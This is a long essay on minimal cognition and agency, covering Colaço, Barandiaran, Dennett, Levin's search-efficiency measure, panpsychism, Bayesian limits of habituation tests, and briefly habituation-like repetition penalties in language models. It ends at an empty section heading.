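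Colaço's other way of avoiding the honorific conclusion is generativity, which means using a broad concept to discover something new. *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive* (Colaço, 2022) proposes treating such concepts as hypotheses. For example, Lyon defines memory as the capacity to retain information for any length of time greater than zero. This is hard to accept as a statement of what memory is, but as a hypothesis it groups slime moulds with people and prompts researchers to look for other properties the two share. If researchers find none, they can drop the definition.

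Colaço's standard, too, requires research on the unconventional system to lead to discoveries about human or animal learning, as well as about the system itself. The massed–spaced effect was already known from human and animal learning when Kukushkin and colleagues found it in kidney cells. A discovery in the other direction would be, for example, a training schedule that works unusually well in kidney cells and then turns out to improve memory in people.

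Samanta and colleagues defend the language of learning partly because it suggests new experiments on ecosystems. The language is generative in that sense, but so far it has not led to any discovery about human cognition. The case for the circuit is slightly stronger, because models that link two leaky integrators suggest that animals may have a fast and a slow memory for the same stimulus, and researchers could look for both in rats.

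Colaço's insistence on a discovery about humans seems stricter than the argument needs. Humans matter to the argument because both sides agree that they are cognitive. If both sides also agree that rats are cognitive, a discovery about rats should count too.

Success would still not prove the conclusion of the four-step argument. A circuit could help to explain learning in rats without being cognitive, just as a thermometer can help to explain fever without having a fever. Colaço accepts that the research may eventually provide good reasons to deny that plants, slime moulds and single cells are cognitive.

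## What agency requires beyond memory

A system can hold a target without learning anything. In a common type of radiator valve, a capsule of wax expands as the room warms and gradually closes the valve. Suppose the radiator gives out 900 watts for every degree the room is below 20 °C, and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 10 °C outside, the room settles at 19 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 18 °C, whereas it would drop to 9 °C if the heating stayed at 900 watts. The valve's opening depends only on the present room temperature, so past cold nights don't change how it responds.

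The habituating circuit's capacitor keeps a trace of past pulses. But the circuit does not hold any quantity at a target value, so neither the fall in its output nor the later recovery counts as success or failure.

It is harder to say what makes 20 °C a goal rather than just the temperature near which the room settles. Under regular pulses, the capacitor also settles into a steady pattern, and it would return to that pattern after being briefly drained. A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. A theory of minimal agency has to distinguish goals from states that a system merely settles into, or explain why the distinction does not matter.

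### Norms that belong to the system

Barandiaran and colleagues apply their three conditions for agency to the first five of these cases. The table below has a column for each condition, and its last two rows add the circuit and the valve.

| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the activity | Norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell |
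| Tremor in Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Habituating circuit | No | No | No |
| Radiator valve | No | Arguably | No |

The circuit and the valve fail the first condition because each counts as a single thing only because people decide to treat it as one. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary cannot depend on an observer. Observers are agents too, so each would need another observer to define its boundary, and so on without end.

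The second condition is difficult to define. An agent does not have to supply the energy for its actions, since a gliding bird uses the wind. Nor does it have to dominate the interaction throughout. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way once they are in the air, but only the dive is an action. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the system sometimes change the conditions of its interaction with the environment:

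dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The system and the environment play the same role in the first two equations. In the third, the system changes one of those conditions, p, during some interval T. For the diver, p changes when the leg muscles push off from the rock. The radiator valve arguably meets this requirement too, because the length of its wax capsule determines how much hot water flows.

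The valve fails the third condition. The householder wants the room at 20 °C, and the valve is no worse off if the room freezes. It would last for years in a drawer without regulating anything. In a living cell, the reactions build a membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise this to any network in which every process depends on another, supports another, and would run down on its own. Such a network is an agent if it also adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep it going. A bacterium dies if it stops making these adjustments.

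*Stentor* meets the definition because it is alive and regulates its interactions, which biologists knew before anyone tested it for habituation. The simulated ecosystem fails to meet it because its two species compete, so each would do better without the other.

Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that agents have goals where physics has equilibria, and norms where physics has laws. A bacterium in chemical equilibrium with its surroundings is dead, whereas a ball at the bottom of a bowl can stay in equilibrium indefinitely.

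If norms come only from what keeps a system going, however, many ordinary mistakes seem to break no norm. For example, infants who have found a toy several times in one place often reach there again after watching someone hide it in another. This mistake, called the A-not-B error, doesn't endanger the infant. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain it as a breakdown in coordination among the infant's goals and patterns of movement. The original definition allows this explanation because the self-sustaining network can consist of habits instead of chemical reactions. The definition also allows for agents that are not alive, although neither the circuit nor the valve comes close to meeting it.

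### Agency as what a predictive strategy tracks

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways a person can predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

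Dennett holds that anything this last strategy predicts reliably and in detail is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that no further fact about its insides is needed. He applies the strategy to people, clams and chess computers, and more modestly to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. An electrician used it to protect a pump from lightning, by assuming that lightning wants the best path to the ground but can be tricked into taking another.

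The radiator valve therefore qualifies as an agent, though with only one desire and a few beliefs about temperature. The circuit is a poor candidate because, unlike *Stentor*, it does not respond to very strong pulses once it has stopped responding to weak ones. An agent that had come to believe that weak pulses were harmless would still respond to very strong ones.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* raises a good objection to the thermostat case. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those actions. Saying that the animal wants food therefore groups facts that a physiological explanation would leave separate. One mechanism already explains everything a thermostat does, so describing it as wanting or believing things groups no facts that the mechanism doesn't already group. If this is right, the intentional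 stance adds much only when a system reaches its goal in several physically different ways.

### Levin's axis of persuadability

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, turns Dennett's idea into an engineering programme called TAME. Levin ranks systems by which methods of influence work on them, along an "axis of persuadability" with four example points:

- A mechanical clock changes its behaviour only if someone alters its parts, which requires detailed knowledge of how it works.
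- With a thermostat, it is enough to know how to change the set temperature.
- An animal responds to rewards and punishments, so a trainer can know nothing about its nerve cells.
- A person may change course after hearing a good argument.

Experiments determine where a system belongs. The right place is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. Pigeons can learn to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, and training them to do this is far easier than wiring up their neurons. At the other extreme, supposing that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold doesn't help anyone improve the flask.

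The valve belongs at the thermostat's place on the line, since turning its dial changes its target. The circuit doesn't fit very well anywhere on the line. An experimenter can lower its output just by sending pulses, without opening the box, which resembles training an animal. But the circuit has no target to reset and nothing that would serve as a reward. One line cannot show both how far experience changes a system and whether the system pursues anything. Levin does say that cognition has more than one dimension, and he separately lists three hallmarks of a "Self": it pursues goals, has compound memories such as associations, and can be rewarded or punished.

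Some of the best evidence for the approach comes from planarian flatworms, which regrow whole bodies from fragments. Researchers used drugs to change the voltage pattern across the tissue of one-headed worms. The worms still looked normal, but when the researchers cut them, middle fragments grew a head at each end. Fragments cut later did the same in plain water, though the worms' genes had not changed. Levin interprets the voltage pattern as a stored target that the cells work towards, like the setting on a thermostat. The pattern is certainly a memory, because it outlasts the treatment and affects later growth. A more modest interpretation is that the voltage at each wound triggers nearby cells to build a head, without any stored plan of the whole worm.

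Levin responds to doubts that thermostats have goals by arguing that human goals must have evolved from more primitive versions, and that a simple homeostatic circuit is a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. This evolutionary argument supports looking for simple goals in cells, but it doesn't extend to thermostats, because we did not evolve from them. To include them, Levin must also claim that having goals does not depend on what a system is made of or where its target came from. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the origin of the target does matter.

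Levin's ranking also depends on the available tools. If neuroscientists could easily rewire a pigeon, training might no longer be the most efficient way to control it, even though the pigeon would be the same. Levin accepts that such judgements are relative to an observer. A ranking of this kind is reasonable for choosing a method of control, but it is a poor guide to whether a system acts for itself.

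### Measuring search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a number that could apply to any of these systems. They compare the cost of reaching a goal with the cost of reaching it by a random walk:

K = log₁₀(cost of the random walk / cost of the agent's route)

If a random walk takes 1,000,000 steps on average and the agent takes 1,000, K is 3. Each extra point means ten times the efficiency, and K is 0 for a system that does no better than chance. They offer K as a measure of intelligence, but acknowledge that a high score does not automatically amount to cognition in the demanding sense used by critics such as Adams.

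Before calculating K, the researcher has to define a problem space, which consists of the possible states (including the goal), the moves between them and the resources each move takes, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of scoring states, and how far ahead the system can look.

One of their examples is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards higher concentrations of a chemical signal. They estimate the time a random walk would take to cover a distance L as L²/D, where D measures how quickly randomly moving cells spread out. With L at 100 micrometres and D between 30 and 40 square micrometres per minute, the random walk takes 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They say the cell takes about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient as the random walk and gives a K of about 2.2 to 2.3.

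That estimate is probably too high. Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that the cell puts out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. Even if each protrusion moved the cell forward by its full length, the cell would need about 500 seconds to travel 100 micrometres, which gives a K of 1.5 to 1.6.

The size of the dish matters too. Suppose a randomly moving cell is in a narrow corridor, with the food a distance L ahead and a wall a distance W behind. Its average time to reach the food is

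(L² + 2LW) / 2D.

With the wall right behind the cell, this time is L²/2D. Moving the wall back by 900 micrometres makes it 19 times as long, because the cell can now wander off in the wrong direction. An amoeba that follows the signal straight to the food still takes the same time, so K rises by about 1.3 even though the amoeba steers no better.

For planarian worms, the choice of problem space has a far larger effect. In barium chloride, the worms' heads disintegrate, but within 37 days most of the worms grow new heads that tolerate the chemical. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires one particular combination of ten, and that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours. A blind search would then take about 10²⁰ years, so K is about 21. If five genes were enough, the same calculation would give a K of about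 8.6.

They call the assumption of ten genes conservative, but nobody has shown that ten must change together. If each change helped a little by itself, even a simple step-by-step search would be much faster than the random one. The worm also may not have searched much. Levin suggests elsewhere that its cells may treat barium's effects like overexcitation, a kind of stress their ancestors encountered. In that case, K would overstate the worm's own search, because the response had largely evolved already.

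### A ball rolling downhill

A ball can score better than the amoeba. If we divide a slope into 1,000 positions, with a wall at the top where the ball starts, the ball rolls to the bottom in 1,000 steps. A random walk, equally likely to go up or down at each step, takes 1,000² steps on average, so K is 3. Dividing the same slope into 10,000 positions raises K to 4.

The radiator valve would also score above zero, because a randomly fluctuating heater would take longer to bring the room to 19 °C. The circuit would too, if someone declared the capacitor's steady pattern to be its goal. K measures how efficiently a system reaches a state, not whether that state is a goal.

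Chis-Ciure and Levin do not discuss the ball, but their framework suggests a reply. They require that the way states are scored reflect objectives inherent in the system, and a ball presumably has none. This excludes the ball only because the researcher has already decided what has objectives, so K cannot be evidence on that question.

They also require the random walk to obey the same physical constraints as the agent. If gravity stops the ball from rolling uphill, the random walk can't go uphill either, and the ball's K falls to 0. This reply is better but hard to apply consistently. The amoeba's receptors and internal chemistry also make it turn towards the signal, and counting them as constraints would reduce the amoeba's advantage over the random walk in the same way. Someone must therefore decide which causes belong to the problem and which belong to the agent's way of solving it.

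Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that observers define the problem spaces and that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random walk used for comparison. They consider it a strength that researchers using K must state these choices openly. This helps when comparing two strains of amoeba in the same dish, but it does not make a worm's K of 21 comparable with an amoeba's K of 2. Levin says in his 2022 paper that a minimal kind of goal-directedness runs through all of physics, so he might accept that the ball has a little of it.

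Other theorists have tried to exclude a ball rolling in a bowl. According to *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020), the philosopher Ernest Nagel required several internal parts that respond to one another and correct deviations, which a ball lacks. The biologist Ernst Mayr required an internal programme. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) connects agency with a system's control over itself, whereas the shape of the bowl steers the ball. But a radiator valve and its radiator correct deviations, so these proposals exclude the ball more easily than simple machines.

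### Experiments that would add evidence of agency

To look for a goal, the experimenter has to interfere with how the system reaches some state. Lee and McShea measure persistence and plasticity. Persistence is how much more often than chance a system moves towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is how much longer its route gets when it starts further away, compared with the ideal route. They applied both measures to bacteria following a chemical and to a person following heat. They do not claim that a high score identifies a goal-directed system, and a ball in a bowl would also score well on persistence.

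Blocking the usual route is a harder test. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes the psychologist William James on bubbles rising through water. The bubbles stay trapped under an upturned jar, although moving a short way down and around the rim would free them, whereas Romeo, blocked by a wall, finds another way to Juliet. The obstacle should force the system to move away from its goal first, as when a dog has to go round a fence to reach food. The experimenter also needs a control with no food or signal, because a cell that moves at random will sometimes get round a barrier by luck.

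Levin describes two cases from animal development. As a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move into new positions. When researchers made tadpoles with these organs in the wrong places, the organs took unusual paths, sometimes overshot and came back, and still usually produced a fairly normal frog. In newts, a cross-section of a kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells. When researchers made the cells much larger, fewer of them formed the tube, and when the cells were largest, a single cell bent around itself to form it. In both cases, the tissues reached nearly the same shape by a different physical process, which neither a ball nor a radiator valve can do.

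An engineer could still build a heating system that switches to a second boiler if the first fails. The obstacle should therefore be one that neither a designer nor evolution has prepared the system for. This is why the worms' response to barium is interesting even if its K is unreliable.

One experiment on *Stentor* could test both memory and agency. Researchers would pair cells and give both cells in a pair exactly the same taps. Each contraction by the first cell would stop the taps for five minutes, while the second cell's contractions would have no effect on them. The taps should be at least a minute apart so that both cells have time to extend again. Habituation alone should change both cells about equally, since they receive the same taps. If the first cells in many pairs came to contract more readily than their partners, this would be evidence that *Stentor* adjusts its behaviour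 to the results of that behaviour. Researchers would need to assign the roles at random and reverse them in a second round, because some cells are more sensitive than others.

Another experiment could test whether habituation serves a norm of the cell's own. Researchers could treat some *Stentor* cells with KN-93, the drug that slows their habituation, and grow treated and untreated cells for several days, with and without harmless taps. If habituation helps the cell by saving feeding time, the taps should slow the growth of treated cells more than that of untreated ones. Comparing the untapped groups would show how much the drug alone harms growth. The circuit can't be tested this way because it has no growth or survival for habituation to improve.

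## Panpsychism and the risk of attributing too much mind

The Greek philosopher Thales concluded that magnets have minds because they can move themselves, which he thought only things with minds could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* counts this as an early step towards panpsychism, the view that mind or experience is a fundamental and ubiquitous feature of the physical world. Thales inferred what a magnet has inside from what it does, much as some researchers now draw inferences from a habituation curve. Most modern arguments for panpsychism do not depend on how any particular object behaves.

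Calling mind "fundamental" means that nothing more basic explains it, which is how physicists treat electric charge, and calling it "ubiquitous" means that it occurs throughout the material world. Most panpsychists today credit an electron with some extremely simple experience but not with thoughts, such as beliefs or hopes. They can also deny that a rock has a mind, as long as they hold that its particles have experiences. A panpsychist could say the same about the habituating circuit.

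Panpsychists disagree about how these tiny experiences relate to a human mind:

- Constitutive panpsychism: a human mind consists of simpler experiences, usually those of particles, as a party consists of people dancing and drinking.
- Emergentist panpsychism: the particles' experiences cause a human mind, which is something further. In one version the particles fuse into the larger mind and lose their own experiences.
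- Cosmopsychism: the universe as a whole has experience, and individual minds are portions of it or depend on it.
- Panprotopsychism, a close relative: particles have no experience, but they have some other property that would fully explain experience once enough of them combine in the right way.

### The combination problem

Constitutive panpsychism has particular trouble explaining how many small experiences could add up to one large one. In 1890 William James imagined packing a hundred feelings together. Each would remain the same feeling, containing no awareness of the others. If a hundred-and-first feeling then appeared, belonging to the whole group, it would be a new fact that nobody could have deduced from the original hundred. By contrast, anyone who knows where all the bricks in a wall are can deduce that there is a wall.

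The philosopher Sam Coleman argues that such combinations are contradictory, because a point of view includes some experiences and excludes others. If one subject sees only red and another sees only blue, a mind that combined their points of view would have to see only red and also only blue.

Philip Goff, who defends panpsychism, raises a different difficulty. He describes a creature that is physically identical to a person and whose particles all have experiences, but which feels nothing as a whole. If such a creature is possible, the particles' experiences are not enough to make a human mind. Many panpsychists cannot easily dismiss this argument, because they use one of the same form against physicalism, the view that physical facts account for everything. They argue that physicalism is false because a creature could have a human body and no experience.

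Cosmopsychists start from one large experience, so they don't have to combine small ones, but they have to explain how it divides into many separate minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, panpsychists generally agree that nobody has fully solved the combination problem. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) judges it at least as intractable as the original problem of explaining experience. Panpsychists therefore have no agreed rule for telling which collections of particles have a mind of their own. *Stentor* might have one, or it might only contain many particles that each feel something.

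### Degrees of mind, and minds in other materials

People often confuse panpsychism with the view that mental capacities come in degrees. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin holds that we should ask "what kind and how much" intelligence or consciousness a system has, not whether it has any. But a quantity that comes in degrees can still be zero, as wealth is for someone with no money.

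One argument for panpsychism starts from gradual change. In 1874 the mathematician William Clifford argued that nobody can point to the place in the line of descent where consciousness first appeared, so even an amoeba must have something of the same nature as our own consciousness. The psychologist Max Velmans similarly argues that theories on which consciousness appears suddenly all require a kind of "miracle", and that to avoid it we may need to treat consciousness as primal, as physics treats matter and energy.

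The origin of life is a good counterexample to Clifford's argument. Chemistry probably turned into biology by small steps, with no exact moment when the first living thing appeared, but hydrogen atoms are not slightly alive. Goff replies that consciousness, unlike life, has no borderline cases, because either there is something it is like to be a creature, however faint, or there is nothing. If so, experience must have begun with one exact rearrangement of particles, and it seems arbitrary that it began with that one rather than another. This reply strengthens Clifford's argument, but anyone who thinks the boundary of consciousness is blurred cannot use it. Davoody Beni and Pietarinen (2026), in *TAMING of the abrupt emergence*, favour a smooth account of how consciousness came about, which is compatible with there having been no consciousness at first.

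The other view that people confuse with panpsychism is multiple realisability, the idea that different materials can implement the same mental function. Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, compare cognition with computation, which machines and organisms carry out by very different means. Similarly, people have built clocks from pendulums, quartz crystals and dripping water, but most objects are not clocks. Someone who thinks that mind depends on organisation can likewise deny that a badly organised system has a mind, whatever its material, whereas a panpsychist attributes experience even to an electron, regardless of organisation.

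### Theories of consciousness beyond the brain

Rouleau and Levin have also argued that existing theories of consciousness do not single out brains. In *Brains and Where Else?*, they look for features of each popular theory that would tie experience specifically to the brain and mostly find none, because the operations the theories describe also occur elsewhere. They attribute the focus on brains to convention and "limitations of imagination".

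According to global workspace theory, for example, many parts of the brain process information locally, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it is strong enough to enter a central network that spreads it widely. If we replace "parts of the brain" with "components", the theory describes any system in which local processors compete to broadcast a signal. An office computer network might then qualify, and so might a liver, if its cells process signals locally and some of those signals spread through the whole organ.

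A blog post about the preprint, *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism*, objects that researchers developed these theories within neuroscience and biology and took a lot for granted, including a body with senses, the ability to act, memories of past events and imagination. A computer network has very little of this. In Rouleau and Levin's defense, the post fairly points out that the more of this background we require, the fewer animals qualify. Anyone who wants to include all animals will probably have to include much else, living and non-living.

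*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. There are fairly trivial ways to satisfy every perspective on consciousness that the project considered, and it is unclear how strictly to apply requirements that researchers developed for humans.

­The objection is also persuasive because much of the evidence for these theories comes from comparing conscious and unconscious processing in people.

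Such a comparison can show what makes the difference inside a brain that is already capable of consciousness, but it doesn't show that the same thing would be enough anywhere else. Turning a key starts a car, for example, only because the car already has a working engine.

Rouleau and Levin have still found a gap in theories of consciousness. If a theory's wording applies to a liver, either the liver is conscious or the theory has left out something that its supporters should specify. Critics of cellular consciousness sometimes overlook this. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, write that all the standard theories limit consciousness to organisms with neurons and a sufficiently complex brain. But they also write that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts interact, attributes some consciousness even to simple non-living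 systems.

*Integrated information theory* (2026) accepts that the theory implies a form of panpsychism and argues that this is not a problem. On this account, every physical system either contains something conscious or belongs to a larger system that does, so an object need not be conscious itself. Researchers can apply the concept of integrated information even to a photodiode, a simple light detector, but *What is exactly the problem with panpsychism?* (2022) points out that no evidence confirms that a photodiode is conscious. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, written by a large group of researchers, goes further and argues that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle.

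Rouleau and Levin accept the label "panpsychism", up to a point. In the comments under *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism*, the blog's author quotes their conclusion that "a kind of panpsychism" should be the baseline assumption, and that people who believe in sharp transitions should have to justify them. Their version starts from physical processes that gradually scale up into minds, and does not clearly attribute experience to electrons. It also puts the burden of proof in an odd place. Gradual evolution is a good reason to expect intermediate cases, but we can't infer from it how simple a system can be and still have some degree of mind.

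### From sensing materials to minds

The computer scientist Dodig-Crnkovic draws a similar continuum in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* but marks where cognition begins. The continuum starts with materials such as shape-memory alloys, which return to an earlier shape when heated, and gels that can store information. Dodig-Crnkovic calls their behaviour "proto-cognition", a forerunner of cognition that helped to make life possible. Dodig-Crnkovic argues that cognition itself starts with living things, because they maintain themselves and things can go well or badly for them. The continuum then runs from single cells through tissues and whole bodies to reflective human thought.

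Dodig-Crnkovic is therefore not a panpsychist, and mentions panpsychists only to set their view aside. On this account, the nickelate crystal and the capacitor circuit are at most proto-cognitive. The boundary is reasonable, though the prefix "proto-" is easy to misunderstand. Dodig-Crnkovic writes that these materials respond to different stimuli in ways that resemble preference or avoidance, but a sponge also responds differently to water and oil, swelling only in water, without preferring either.

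The treatment of experience is less consistent. Dodig-Crnkovic explains that words such as "sentience", when applied to the simplest organisms, refer to how they regulate themselves and not to felt experience. On that reading, calling bacteria sentient is a modest claim, but the reading conflicts with the paper's definition of sentience, which includes subjective experience. A reader given good evidence that bacteria regulate themselves could therefore come away believing that they have subjective experience.

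The framework predicts that, if cognition depends on how a living system is organised, disrupting the connections between cells should impair the body's regulation even when signalling within each cell still works. Experiments on regenerating flatworms fit this prediction. But a biologist who thinks flatworm tissue has no mind would also expect damage to communication between cells to disrupt regeneration, so the experiments do little to decide between the two views.

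### What a pass can show

The same problem affects habituation tests, and probability theory shows how large it is. Suppose that 1 per cent of a collection of unfamiliar systems have minds. Suppose also that 90 per cent of systems with minds pass a habituation test, and that 60 per cent of those without minds pass too, because so many simple things show a declining and recovering response. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system which passes has a mind is

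(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.60) ≈ 0.015.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 systems have minds, and 90 of them pass an easy test, along with 5,940 of the 9,900 without minds. A pass then raises the probability that a system has a mind from 1 per cent to only about 1.5 per cent. A failure lowers it to about 0.25 per cent, so the test is more informative when a system fails it.

Suppose researchers find a harder test that simple circuits fail, so that only 2 per cent of mindless systems pass. Even if only half of the systems with minds pass, a pass raises the probability of a mind from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 25, compared with 1.5 for the easy test. The next table shows how the result depends on the starting probability.

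| Probability before the test | Easy test, pass | Easy test, fail | Hard test, pass | Hard test, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.25% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 97% | 83% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who is certain that every system has a mind will believe it whatever the test shows. They cannot cite a pass as evidence, because a result can support a belief only if the opposite result would have counted against it. Someone who is 95 per cent confident beforehand can learn from the test, but will still think that a system that fails the easy test probably has a mind. If they then report finding a mind, the report mostly reflects what they already believed.

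Repeating an easy test does not help much. If ten tests were independent and each had the pass rates of the easy one, passing them all would raise the probability that a system has a mind from 1 per cent to about 37 per cent. But habituation tests are not independent, since two leaky integrators can produce several hallmarks at once. Once we know that a system contains them, further hallmarks of that kind are almost no additional evidence that it has a mind. A device that engineers built to satisfy the hallmarks will pass whether or not it has a mind.

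The effect of anaesthetics on plants is weaker evidence of pain than it looks. Supporters of cellular consciousness have argued from this effect that plants must feel pain. Robinson and colleagues reply that plant cells contain many of the same components that anaesthetics act on in animals, including certain ion channels. We would therefore expect anaesthetics to affect plants whether or not plants feel anything.

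Estimating the pass rates is the hardest part in practice. Researchers can do this for learning by testing animals that clearly learn and devices that clearly don't, but each of us has direct knowledge of only one case of experience, our own. *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, in The MIT Press Reader, infers that other people have experiences from their similarity to us, and notes that the inference becomes harder as species become more alien. Researchers therefore have no sample of single cells known to have experiences in which to measure how many pass.

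### The panpsychist's reply

Panpsychists can accept all of this, because most of them never relied on such tests. In Nautilus' *A Clash of Perspectives on Panpsychism*, one supporter says the view is attractive mainly because it accounts for the reality of consciousness, not observations. Roelofs (2021), in *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?*, agrees that panpsychism is not a scientific hypothesis but denies that it conflicts with science.

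One of the main arguments for panpsychism comes from Thomas Nagel and has four premises: living things consist of ordinary matter; their mental states are real; all the properties of a complex organism follow intelligibly from the properties of its parts; and mental states do not follow intelligibly from physical properties alone. If all four are true, ordinary matter must also have non-physical properties that give rise to minds. These might be experiences or the properties that panprotopsychists propose. Physicalists usually reject the fourth premise, or say that it reflects how we think about experience rather than what experience is.

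Another argument for panpsychism is that physics describes what an electron does, such as repelling other electrons, but not what it is in itself. The only matter we know from the inside is our own brains, and some of that matter involves experience. Goff argues that the simplest guess is that other matter does too. But a brain is a very unusual object, so it is a poor sample for judging all matter. Goff can reply that brains contain the same kinds of particles as everything else, but this helps only if experience comes from the particles and not from their arrangement, which is what the two sides disagree about.

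Neither argument depends on what slime moulds or circuits can do. Both would be just as strong if *Stentor* had never habituated, so a panpsychist who relies on them should not count habituation as extra support. *Cosmopsychism and Consciousness Research* nevertheless cites learning and problem-solving in slime moulds, bacteria and plants as a reason to think that consciousness may extend far beyond brains. Those findings are good evidence against the claim that only brains can learn, but they provide little support for a conscious universe.

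Emergentist panpsychism is easier to test. If a human or animal mind is something more than its particles, we might expect it to have effects of its own. The philosopher David Papineau argues that neuroscience and cell biology have found no sign of such effects. Habituation is poor evidence for them, since a capacitor and a diode can produce it.

Panpsychists can still use the tests to study organisation. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) says that if panpsychism is true, a system could pass the paper's tests, but we could infer little about consciousness that panpsychism had not already assumed. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that panpsychism and cosmopsychism both seem to require a system to be "appropriately organised" before it has a mind of its own. A habituation test might reveal part of that organisation. To conclude anything about a mind, a panpsychist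 would also need to know which kinds of organisation combine small experiences into one, which is the combination problem.

### When having no brain settles the matter in advance

The first row of the table shows the opposite error. Someone who assigns zero probability to learning without a brain will not change their mind after any experiment. Jennings's work on *Stentor* suffered partly from such assumptions. Rouleau and Levin complain that scientists still call a change "learning" in an animal but merely "adaptation" in a slime mould, even when the measurements are indistinguishable. They want everyone to apply the same behavioural standard to every system, whatever its origin or material.

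For learning, this is largely right. If a rat and a slime mould both pass a properly controlled test, the lack of a brain is no reason to deny that the slime mould has learned. But two systems that look alike on one test may differ on another, as *Stentor* and the capacitor circuit do when the stimulus is strong. Rouleau and Levin also write that if the tools of neuroscience "cannot tell the difference" between neurons and other cells, perhaps scientists should drop the distinction. But a tool can miss a real difference, just as a bathroom scale gives the same reading for a dog and a sack of flour of equal weight.

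Experience needs a separate standard, as Rouleau and Levin partly acknowledge. They accept that a system could in principle produce the same behaviour without sentience, but still propose to infer sentience from behaviour because we have nothing better. Robinson and colleagues point out that a system can process information, and so count as cognitive in a broad sense, without feeling anything. But they go too far in the other direction when they argue that a few chemical reactions explain how a bacterium finds food and so leave no place for consciousness. A complete physical account of a human brain might not mention experience either, yet people are conscious. The chemistry shows only that we don't need consciousness to explain the bacterium's behaviour.

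They also suggest a better method, which is to identify functional and anatomical markers of humans' simple, unreflective experiences, rather than their sophisticated ones, and then check for those markers in other organisms. This avoids requiring language or self-awareness of a cell. To avoid attributing experience too readily, researchers should also check for the markers in unconscious human processes and simple circuits, and drop any that appear there just as often.

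*Tractatus de Conscientia* (2026) calls agreement between several kinds of evidence the gold standard, and treats consciousness and agency as separate claims. In *Stentor*, behaviour, electrical recordings and drug experiments together make a good case for habituation. But this evidence all concerns how the cell's response changes, so it does not make a case for experience. A much better start would be to find in *Stentor* a marker that reliably separates conscious from unconscious perception in people and that simple circuits lack.

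Researchers may have to decide how to treat a system before they have such evidence. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* considers attempts to revive brains after death, which could cause severe suffering. It describes the evidence for cellular consciousness as far from proof, but finds "because it does not involve a neuron" an unconvincing reason to dismiss it. It recommends taking less plausible theories into account when doing so is not unduly burdensome and does not weaken other precautions. A laboratory that sees a 1 per cent chance of suffering can follow that advice without claiming that the tissue feels anything.

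## What the tests say about artificial agents

One line of arithmetic can make a text generator habituate. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) had language models continue a single opening sentence for 4,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models soon began to repeat themselves. To reduce the repetition, Ono Filho divided each token's probability by 1.15 for every time it had appeared in the last 512 positions. A token that has appeared ten times in that span is about a quarter as likely as it would otherwise be, and the penalty disappears after 512 tokens without it.

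Ono Filho calls this rule "habituation" and claims no novelty for it. The rule produces decline and recovery, and also specificity, because it treats each token separately. But it is part of the program that picks the tokens, not the model. The model itself seems to sensitize, since earlier work that Ono Filho cites found that a token becomes more probable each time it repeats. Different parts of the same software can therefore respond to repetition in opposite ways.

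Engineers have also used habituation on purpose. *Novelty Detection on a Mobile Robot Using Habituation* describes a robot that ignores familiar surroundings and picks out new ones. It does this with one equation from an older model of a synapse.

Failing the habituation test means just as little for software. People ignore a repeated alarm partly because checking it takes time they need for something else. An agent that can check an alarm for a fraction of a cent may do best by checking it every time.

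### The gaming problem

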